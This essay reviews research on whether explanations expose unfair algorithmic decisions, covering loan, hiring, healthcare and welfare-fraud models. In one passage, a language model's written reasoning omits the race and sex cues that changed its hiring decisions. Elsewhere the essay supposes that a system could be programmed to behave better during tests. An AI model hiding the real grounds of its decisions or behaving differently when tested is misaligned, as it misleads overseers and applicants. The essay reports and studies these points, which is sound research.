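Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. They saw the output of a biased model, which predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men but only 40% of the women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and another instead used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart, based on the model's weights, showing how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

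The charts made people more likely to recognise that the gender version was unfair, but made no significant difference for the university version. With both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. Some participants adopted the model's low rating of the women's colleges, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college".

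Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They also told some of those using the university version which colleges were associated with women. When these participants also had charts, they became more likely to call the model unfair and approved more women. Both disclosures concern the population, which the charts did not cover. Even so, people who had the charts and the disclosures made no fairer decisions than people who had neither. Participants in every condition made fairer decisions than the model alone. The researchers assigned the genders and universities to real loan records, which let them control the bias exactly but made the cases partly artificial.

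In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. One model relied on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", and another on words that indicate gender, such as "husband". Both gave the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so they differed only in their apparent reasons. Six of the recommendations were wrong in a stereotypical way, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Some participants saw the words the model relied on highlighted, while a control group saw only the recommendations.

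In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants thought a model that relied on gendered words was less fair than one that relied on job-related words, although both made exactly the same mistakes. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model that used gendered words, but they were no more likely to overrule its mistakes than its correct recommendations. Seeing gendered words highlighted led them to label more women as professors, whether or not this was right, which narrowed the difference in error rates between men and women. Seeing job-related words highlighted widened it. The highlighting accurately showed which words each model used, since both models were simple enough for the method to describe, but it didn't show participants which recommendations were wrong, which they needed to know.

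An explanation can also reassure people by what it includes. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 83 participants each saw eight candidates, with one of three amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail, such as the model's accuracy and charts of the candidate's grades.

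Participants who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least detail, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule. These results are a reason to be wary of letting a company choose which true facts to put in an explanation. They are not evidence against feature attributions, which would have exposed the rule and which Correll and colleagues deliberately left out.

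*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from 48 people who made mock parole decisions. When a display beside each AI recommendation indicated how ethnically biased the AI was, participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups, and adding the display made decisions only marginally fairer than balanced recommendations without it. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people react to a warning about bias. It did not test whether anyone could produce an accurate warning for a real system.

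All four experiments used members of the public or other non-specialists, mostly recruited online. A trained investigator might learn more from the same charts, particularly with data on the groups as well. But Deck and colleagues cite researchers who think a fairness audit needs no explanations at all if the main concern is outcomes.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether language models discriminated when choosing candidates for interview, and whether the models' stated reasons revealed any discrimination. They gave the models real CVs, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and compared how often each version was selected. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

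In a simple test with little context, these instructions worked and the differences almost vanished. The differences returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men. This is disparate treatment whichever group benefits, and an investigator who looked only for bias against Black candidates would have missed it.

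The gaps were also hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given a description of Meta's culture and answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, then came back when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

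Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing the models' decisions. They also searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that cited race or gender. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, and at 63 CVs for which its decision changed when only the race or sex suggested by the name did. They found no acknowledgement of either in its reasoning. Someone reading one rejected candidate's explanation would have found ordinary remarks about qualifications.

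They then changed the models' internals. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as race often corresponds to a particular direction in them. To find it, they ran the model on texts about Black and white people, averaged its internal numbers for each group and took the difference. They did the same for women and men. While the model read a CV, they adjusted each internal list of numbers *v* as follows:

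$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

Here *u*<sub>d</sub> is the direction for race or gender, ⟨*v*, *u*<sub>d</sub>⟩ measures how far *v* lies along it, and *b*<sub>d</sub> is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks could try the method only on four open models, because it needs access to a model's internals. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current products.

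In another test, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models preferred candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The same adjustment greatly reduced this preference, although the researchers had built it without any information about colleges. This is good evidence that the models treated the college as a sign of race, which a list of attributions could not have established because it would show only that the college mattered. A college can also signal prestige or region, so race may not have been the only influence.

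### Explanations as leads for an investigator

Explanations are most useful for exposing direct use of a protected characteristic. A Finnish man, for example, learned that he would have got a loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. That single counterfactual was strong evidence of disparate treatment, even without data about other applicants.

To find cases where changing only an applicant's protected characteristics changes a neural network's output, someone has to search an enormous number of possible applicants. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this search. A mathematical solver either finds a case where the output changes by more than a chosen amount or proves that there is none. If it finds one, the tool searches near that case for the worst examples. In a network trained on American census data, it found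 people for whom different combinations of protected characteristics, with everything else held constant, produced 19 clearly different outputs.

The tool next fits a small decision tree that describes the conditions under which the network is highly sensitive to protected characteristics. A developer can act on this explanation. When Akash and colleagues used it to guide repairs, the number of discriminatory cases fell from 2,245 to about 770. But the tool needs access to the whole network, and it tests only characteristics that the network takes as inputs. The invented lender would pass automatically because it has no ethnicity field to change.

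For a lender like that, an explanation can still point to a suspicious proxy. The formula shows an investigator that only three features matter, so there are only three to compare across groups. With a weighted sum, the gap between two groups' average scores is each weight multiplied by the groups' difference on that feature, added up:

$$\bar s_A-\bar s_B=\sum_i w_i\,(\bar x_{i,A}-\bar x_{i,B})$$

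In the port, members of group A have moved once on average and members of group B three times. The groups are otherwise alike, so address changes account for the entire 2-point gap. Without the formula, the investigator would know that group B gets fewer loans but not which feature to challenge.

The investigator can remove address changes from the formula and run it again. All 200 applicants in the port would score 3 and get loans, up from 110, and the approval ratio would rise to 1. The lender would probably object that many of the extra 90 borrowers would default. Whether the lender may keep the penalty then depends on how well address changes predict default, and on whether another rule could predict default equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

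## Can people use an explanation to overturn a wrong decision?

Many advocates of explanations expect them to expose mistakes. If a bank tells an applicant that asking for a larger loan would have improved their chances, the applicant can reply that this makes no sense and demand a different decision. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out that recognising such mistakes depends on intuition. The explanation only describes the model's rule, and someone has to use common sense or expertise to judge whether the rule is bad.

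Sometimes this works very well. Researchers found that a model that predicted pneumonia complications had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong. Asthma patients in the hospital records had done better, but only because they monitored their breathing, came in earlier and received faster treatment.

Intuition is less useful when a pattern is strange but not clearly wrong. Selbst and Barocas ask what an expert should think if the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. The link might be an accident of the data or a real discovery. People are also good at inventing reasons after the fact, and they can reject a sound rule because it is unfamiliar. Lenders and hospitals use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected, so a strange rule isn't necessarily wrong.

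An applicant also has a harder task than the pneumonia researchers, who needed to find a fault in the model. The applicant has to show that the decision in their own case was wrong.

### What counts as a wrong decision?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims, so that an applicant can object without disputing the lender's policy. Suppose a lender wants to approve people who will repay and refuse people who won't. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches what the applicant would in fact do. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it is the one that the applicant's true chance of repaying calls for, given the lender's threshold:

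$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(Y=1\mid X=x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here 1 means approval, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, *x* stands for the applicant's true features, and *τ* is the threshold. The lender's actual decision can differ from this one because its model only estimates the chance of repayment, or because the applicant's file contains false information.

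A decision can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay. Refusing this person is normatively incorrect because they would repay, but epistemically correct because no evidence available at the time could have changed the lender's mind.

A rejected loan applicant's strongest case for reversal is evidence that they would repay the loan. The next strongest is evidence that the lender misjudged what their features warrant. Showing that the model would decide wrongly about a similar person is much weaker, and showing only that it misestimates a similar person's chance of repaying is weaker still. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common kinds of explanation can establish only the last two claims, even if the applicant's intuitions are entirely correct.

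### An error about somebody else

The counterexample has one feature, a number between 0 and 1 that equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender's threshold is 0.5, so it should approve everyone above 0.5. But its model's estimate is twice the true chance until the true chance reaches 0.5, then falls back towards zero, so the lender approves only people whose true chance is between 0.25 and 0.75.

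| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 receives a counterfactual explanation that the model would have approved them at 0.26. They rightly object that two such similar people should get the same decision. The error they have found is the approval at 0.26, so if the lender corrected it, the applicant at 0.20 would still get no loan.

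The applicant at 0.80 gets a very similar explanation, because a change of 0.06 would have reversed their refusal too, but in this case the refusal is the error. Neither applicant can tell whether their own refusal is an error, because the explanation includes the model's decisions but not the true chances.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar case in a decision tree trained on German credit data. It refused someone who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Borrowing more should not make a person a safer borrower, so the model must be wrong either to refuse the smaller loan or to approve the larger one. They picked the most striking example among all the refusals, and the tree was right only 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. The example is therefore little evidence of how often lenders' models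 behave like this.

People can conclude even less from a conflict between their intuition and LIME's explanation. For someone at 0.60 in the counterexample, LIME would accurately report that a higher value lowers the model's estimate, although a higher value should raise it. The estimates nearby are wrong; at 0.55, for instance, the model estimates 0.90. But the model correctly approves everyone close to 0.60.

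The third method, Anchors, looks for a set of conditions that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar people. For example, a smaller tree trained on the German data refused everyone who wanted a loan for more than 31 months and whose checking account fell into certain categories. A loan officer might think that some of these people should be approved because they have good savings. If the officer is right, and enough similar cases meet the conditions for refusal and also have good savings, the model must decide some of them wrongly, though the applicant in question may not be one of them.

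Such explanations may still help people contest a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the applicant has enough evidence to trigger a review. The odd result about the 38 Deutschmarks seems a good reason for a loan officer to look at the file. Freiesleben and colleagues would answer that most models make errors somewhere near most people, so such a clash is a weak signal. If every clash led to a review, the lender might have to review a large share of its refusals.

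### Wrong facts in the file

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Proof that the lender used false information is the hardest for the lender to resist. If the applicant proves the true facts, and the model would approve the applicant on those facts, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.

Correcting an error in the data may not change the decision. Removing somebody else's missed payment from the invented lender's file would reverse the refusal, but correcting the number of moves from three to two would raise the score only to −1, and the refusal would stand. The applicant therefore needs to see the data in the file and find out what the model would do with the corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second "what-if" access.

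A counterfactual explanation is a poor way to discover an error. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her ratio of debt to income as higher than it is. If the bank tells her that it would have accepted a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is already lower, she will spot the mistake. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her about some other change that would have led to approval, and she might then miss the mistake. Showing Aisha her record and asking her to check it is easier and more reliable.

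The law is clearest about errors in personal data, since the GDPR gives people a right to see their data and have errors corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may also extend to letting people test how changes to their data would affect the decision. *Dun & Bradstreet* gives this some support, since the CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. However, the Court did not say that applicants may choose which changes to test.

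### Facts the model never received

An applicant can also accept that the file is accurate and the model is sound, but argue that the lender overlooked other evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and the essay's version history. A professor would normally take these into account, but a model uses only the features it was built to process.

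Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. The proof assumes the best possible model in both cases, but a lender has no such model for every document an applicant might send. For example, it may have no data on how much an employer's guarantee improves the chance of repayment. The proof also assumes that the lender sees the extra facts about everyone, good or bad, while applicants will send only what helps them. The lender therefore has a reason to read the evidence but can reasonably disagree about its weight. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which the applicant has to make the case.

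An explanation can help in that negotiation. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a patient named Yaojun and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual can help him see that his thalassemia is worth bringing up, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. He still needs to know a good deal about diet and anemia to make the connection.

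Freiesleben and colleagues connect this kind of evidence to the right to express one's point of view under Article 22 of the GDPR. That supports a duty to consider what the applicant sends, but does not oblige the lender to agree.

### Equally good models that disagree

A developer could usually have trained many other models that predict just as well but may disagree about a given applicant. Some of the differences between these models come from arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the existence of many equally accurate models as common when outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending.

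Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 30 approve an applicant and 70 refuse. If the correct decision is approval, 70 models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 30 are wrong. At least 30% of the models are therefore wrong about this person. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong})\ge\min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to applicants, but it is a weaker ground for reversal than a false entry. The figure can never exceed one half, and it is only a minimum for the chance that a model drawn at random from the set gets this person wrong. The applicant cannot learn from it how likely this particular refusal was to be wrong. In the example, the lender could point out that most of its models agree with the refusal.

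The meaning of the models' disagreement also depends on its cause. If every model puts the applicant's chance of repaying very close to the threshold, the case is a close call, and any threshold produces some of those. If some models estimate 20% and others 80%, the lender can't learn much from the data about people like this applicant, and so has a much better reason to ask for further evidence.

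*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently a moral problem unless another right is at stake. A lender might say that someone had to be refused. This defense is weaker if the same people are refused repeatedly, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement between similarly accurate models disproportionately affects members of minority groups.

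Lenders may also object to the cost of training so many models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small, varied set can be enough. In one test, disagreement within such a set closely matched disagreement among roughly two million models. A lender could then send the applicants on whom the models disagree to a loan officer, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* proposes for medical cases with unstable predictions. That way, an arbitrary choice of model would not decide the application, although two loan officers might also disagree.

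This kind of evidence has the weakest legal basis. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the GDPR's preamble, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. The preamble isn't binding, and a lender could try to minimise errors without telling applicants about models it never used.

### Letting people test the model

Companies normally choose which counterfactuals to provide, and they often would not pick the ones that help someone contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. To complain, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. An employer could have said, perhaps just as truthfully, that more work experience would have led to one. Even with the right counterfactual, Behm would have had to show that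 the disorder lowered the test result and did not matter for the job.

Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model that refuses a Black woman might still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but approve her if both were. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model several times with changes they choose. They also propose providing case workers who have legal and statistical knowledge, because most people won't know what to look for.

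*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) develops a similar proposal in more detail. Anyone who received an adverse decision could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made it. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

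Stewart supports the proposal with a review of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for claimants without any. Claimants with access did equally well whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail or not at all. The four claimants who received detailed explanations but no other evidence all lost.

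This suggests that access helps claimants win, but doesn't prove it. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases. Stewart was also the only person who classified the cases, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with good cases are more likely to manage that, whatever access they had.

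Repeated testing could also reveal the model. An applicant who knew their own score, and knew that the invented lender used a weighted sum, could work out the whole formula with three tests by changing one feature each time. Fifty tests would reveal far less about a complex model, so a fixed limit on tests protects complex models better than simple ones. Rudin wants lenders to publish the simple ones anyway. A company might also program its system to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

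Testing has the same logical limit as other counterfactuals. The applicant at 0.20 in the counterexample could find out every decision the model would make and still not know their true chance of repaying. Tests are most useful when a changed decision would itself show that the original was wrong, as when an applicant replaces a false entry with the true one or alters a characteristic that the law forbids the lender to consider.

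### Advice for next time

Many applicants are refused without any error, but recourse, which means changing their own circumstances before they reapply, can still help them. Huang and Grote report two moral arguments for recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano hold that people can plan their lives only if they know how to avoid bad decisions, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien value recourse because it gives people real options. Selbst and Barocas also value recourse and think it is the main benefit of counterfactual explanations. They note that Wachter and colleagues proposed these explanations partly to help people contest decisions but concede that contesting a decision probably requires understanding the model's logic.

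*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) sets out four assumptions behind advice drawn from an explanation. One is that a person can act to change one feature without affecting the others. The invented lender would have approved the refused applicant on an income of €3,500. But if the applicant finds a job at that salary in another city and moves there, their score becomes 7 − 3 − 4 = 0, and the lender refuses them again.

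Another assumption is that a lender can tell from its data which change is smallest. One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000, so the two would give different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for the applicant. The advice also assumes that only the loan matters, but someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job to improve a credit score.

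Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, that more of a favourable trait always helps, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. Lenders retrain their models regularly, which is why Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five. And because loans vary in interest rate, a lender could recommend the changes that lead to its most profitable loan, and the applicant might never learn that different changes would have led to a cheaper one.

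To give better advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which most people would not want to share with a bank. Barocas and colleagues suggest a legal duty to give advice in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. They also want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and researchers to study which changes have worked for people in similar circumstances.

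Recourse can also get in the way of contesting a decision. Software that looks for the easiest change will recommend a higher income or fewer debts, even if the decision also depended on the applicant's race. Barocas and colleagues warn that such advice can lead people to believe the outcome was under their control. An applicant might then spend years saving money when they already had grounds for a complaint.

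## What can the training data show that an explanation cannot?

A refused applicant can check their own file for mistakes, but an explanation of the refusal leaves out the other people's records used to train the model. If those records are misleading, the model can learn a bad rule and apply it without error, and a faithful explanation will simply describe that rule.

Some critics therefore want to examine the training data and the label. Data & Society's *Toward Accountability*, adapted from an October 2016 talk by the researcher danah boyd, argues that transparency of an algorithm "is not actually the solution". It attributes the problem to the training data and to how a system changes as new data arrive.

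boyd's main example is crime. American police records contain arrests, charges and convictions, and boyd points out that Black people are more likely than white people to be arrested for the same activities. A model that learns from arrests therefore partly predicts where the police have been looking. If the police then patrol the places it picks out, they will make more arrests there, and the next set of training data will seem to confirm the prediction. Someone who learns that two earlier arrests raised their risk score has received a true explanation that reveals none of this.

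Developers can collect records of the wrong people, measure facts about them badly, or choose a label that differs from what they care about. Explanations sometimes expose these faults, as when LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". But an explanation exposes a fault only if someone finds the rule odd, and many faulty rules look sensible.

### A care programme that predicts costs

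A hypothetical hospital offers extra nursing support to its sickest patients. To choose them, it predicts what each patient's treatment will cost next year and selects everyone whose predicted cost is $8,000 or more. Each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in group A but $1,000 in group B, because group B's patients get less care for the same illness. The example assumes that nobody's health or treatment changes from year to year.

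The model can use two features, last year's costs and the number of conditions on record. Last year's costs predict next year's perfectly, so the model gives the number of conditions no weight.

| Patient | Conditions | Predicted cost | Decision if the label is cost | Decision if the label is conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | $6,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Group A | 4 | $8,000 | Admit | Admit |
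| Group B | 6 | $6,000 | Refuse | Admit |
| Group B | 8 | $8,000 | Admit | Admit |

Patients in group A must have four health conditions to enter the programme, while patients in group B must have eight. A group A patient with three conditions and a group B patient with six are both told that their costs last year were $6,000 and that the hospital would have admitted them at $8,000. Both explanations are faithful. The cost predictions are also exactly right for both groups, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal a problem.

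Anyone with the hospital's records could find the fault by dividing each group's costs by its number of conditions. Besides the costs that the model learned to predict, this requires the patients' conditions, which the model did not use, and their group, which it may never have received.

Suppose the hospital changes only the label and its entry threshold, training a new model to predict the number of conditions and admitting everyone with four or more. The new model relies on the conditions on record, so the group B patient with six gets in and the group A patient with three still does not.

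However, people who get less care also see fewer doctors, so doctors may miss some of their conditions. If doctors have recorded only half of group B's conditions, the patient with six appears to have three, and the hospital refuses them again. Group B's patients then need eight real conditions to enter, as they did when the label was cost. The hospital could not find this out from its records, because the missing diagnoses are absent from both the features and the label, so it would have to re-examine some patients.

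### The real case

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this fault in a commercial algorithm used by hospitals across the United States. By industry estimates, tools of the same kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for a programme of extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

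The algorithm used insurance data such as age, diagnoses, medication and past costs, but not race. Its label was total medical cost in the following year. The researchers had its inputs, scores and label, and linked these to the patients' later health records and bills.

Black and white patients with the same score later cost roughly the same, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

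These counts include only diagnosed conditions, and doctors may have missed some. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than white patients. If doctors had missed more conditions in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap in health would be larger than the recorded one.

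To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill people turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models, without using race, that differed only in their label. Their results are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

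| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting patients' conditions instead of their costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected and found more illness, but it found fewer of the most expensive patients. The dispute over which to predict is therefore about the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend predicting cost, which the researchers themselves call a reasonable choice.

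The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Doctors would have learned from a good global explanation that the score predicted costs, and a doctor who knew about unequal access to care might have suspected a problem, but nobody could have measured the problem without the health records. Doctors also corrected little of it case by case, although they could see information from their patients' records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

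### Who gets into the records

Organisations usually know the outcome only for people they have chosen. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they did poorly at interview. If interviews predict performance, the women at this firm will do worse than men with similar CVs, and a model trained on their records will underrate women in general. The interviews are not in the data, so even someone who inspected every row might miss the cause.

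Rotterdam's welfare department built a model from records with several faults of this kind. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about the top thousand each year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the model was trained on data about 12,707 people the city had already investigated.

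The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. As Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the city handed over the code and the model but withheld the training data to protect privacy, sending charts of each feature instead. The city had accidentally included the real records, without names or postcodes, in the file containing the charts.

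The journalists needed only the model to find out which facts raised a score, because they could change some of its 315 features and run it again. When they entered everyone as having poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they entered everyone as proficient. A large enough collection of counterfactual explanations could have shown the same thing.

The training data showed that there was little evidence behind the most influential feature, age. Younger people got higher scores, but the data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. An explanation could correctly give youth as the main reason for someone's high score without showing this shortage. The city's chart of ages would probably have shown it too, so an organisation can disclose this kind of fault without releasing anyone's record.

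The real records also show which features occur together. When the journalists gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the model flagged only 1.09 times the usual share. But actual parents were over-represented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7, because they were also more likely to have other features that raised the score, such as having been in a relationship. Changing one feature at a time, as many counterfactual explanations do, greatly understates how often the model flagged parents.

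According to internal documents, about half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had chosen whom to investigate partly at random, partly from anonymous tips and partly through themed checks, such as checks of all the men in one area. Mixing these methods can create a false difference between groups. Suppose 20% of both men and women break the rules. If the city checks 100 men at random, it will find about 20 offenders, but if it checks 100 women whom neighbours have reported, it might find 50. A model trained on these cases will rate women as higher risk. Nobody outside the city government knows whether this happened in Rotterdam, because the city declined to explain how it had selected the people in the data.

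### What the records measure

Rotterdam's features sometimes described people poorly. Caseworkers could write general comments about a recipient, and the system turned any comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. As the Pulitzer Center reports, a note that somebody "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. A recipient who learned that a caseworker's comment had raised their score would assume it was critical, so an accurate explanation of the model would mislead them about the caseworker. Half the people in the data also had a 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

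The label was similarly flawed because it put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in one category, even though Rotterdam itself said that many violations arose because recipients had to report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them did not understand. A model that gave higher scores to people with poor Dutch may partly have been predicting who struggles with paperwork.

Even with this unusual access, the journalists could not compare how often each group had broken the rules or how often the model was wrong about each, because the records they received did not include the labels. Their evidence that the model scored groups unequally and learned from bad data is strong, but they could not establish that it wrongly accused one group more often than another.

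An organisation can also disadvantage people by what it fails to record. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer that records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there. American schools are still highly segregated, and minority students attend lower-quality schools on average. The data don't distinguish applicants who excelled at a lower-quality school from their classmates, and an accurate explanation of the model's decisions will cite the school.

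### A readable model and a human label

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, from a June 2025 investigation, describes a readable model with only 15 features. None of them explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background.

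Amsterdam's model was also trained on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. In the city's test on recent applications, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, and the city could have explained each of these decisions accurately without revealing that difference.

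In the city's ordinary process, non-Dutch applicants appeared less likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly investigated, which suggests that the model had not just copied the caseworkers' prejudices. The unrepresentative sample, the labels or a proxy among the features could all have contributed, and the totals that the city released are not enough to show which did. The city reweighted the training data, but new biases emerged in a 2023 pilot and it shelved the system.

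One case concerns a label made from human decisions. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's staff could override its refinancing model until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so, and internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. The office alleges that Earnest then designed another model at least partly to replicate those earlier decisions. Earnest denies the allegations.

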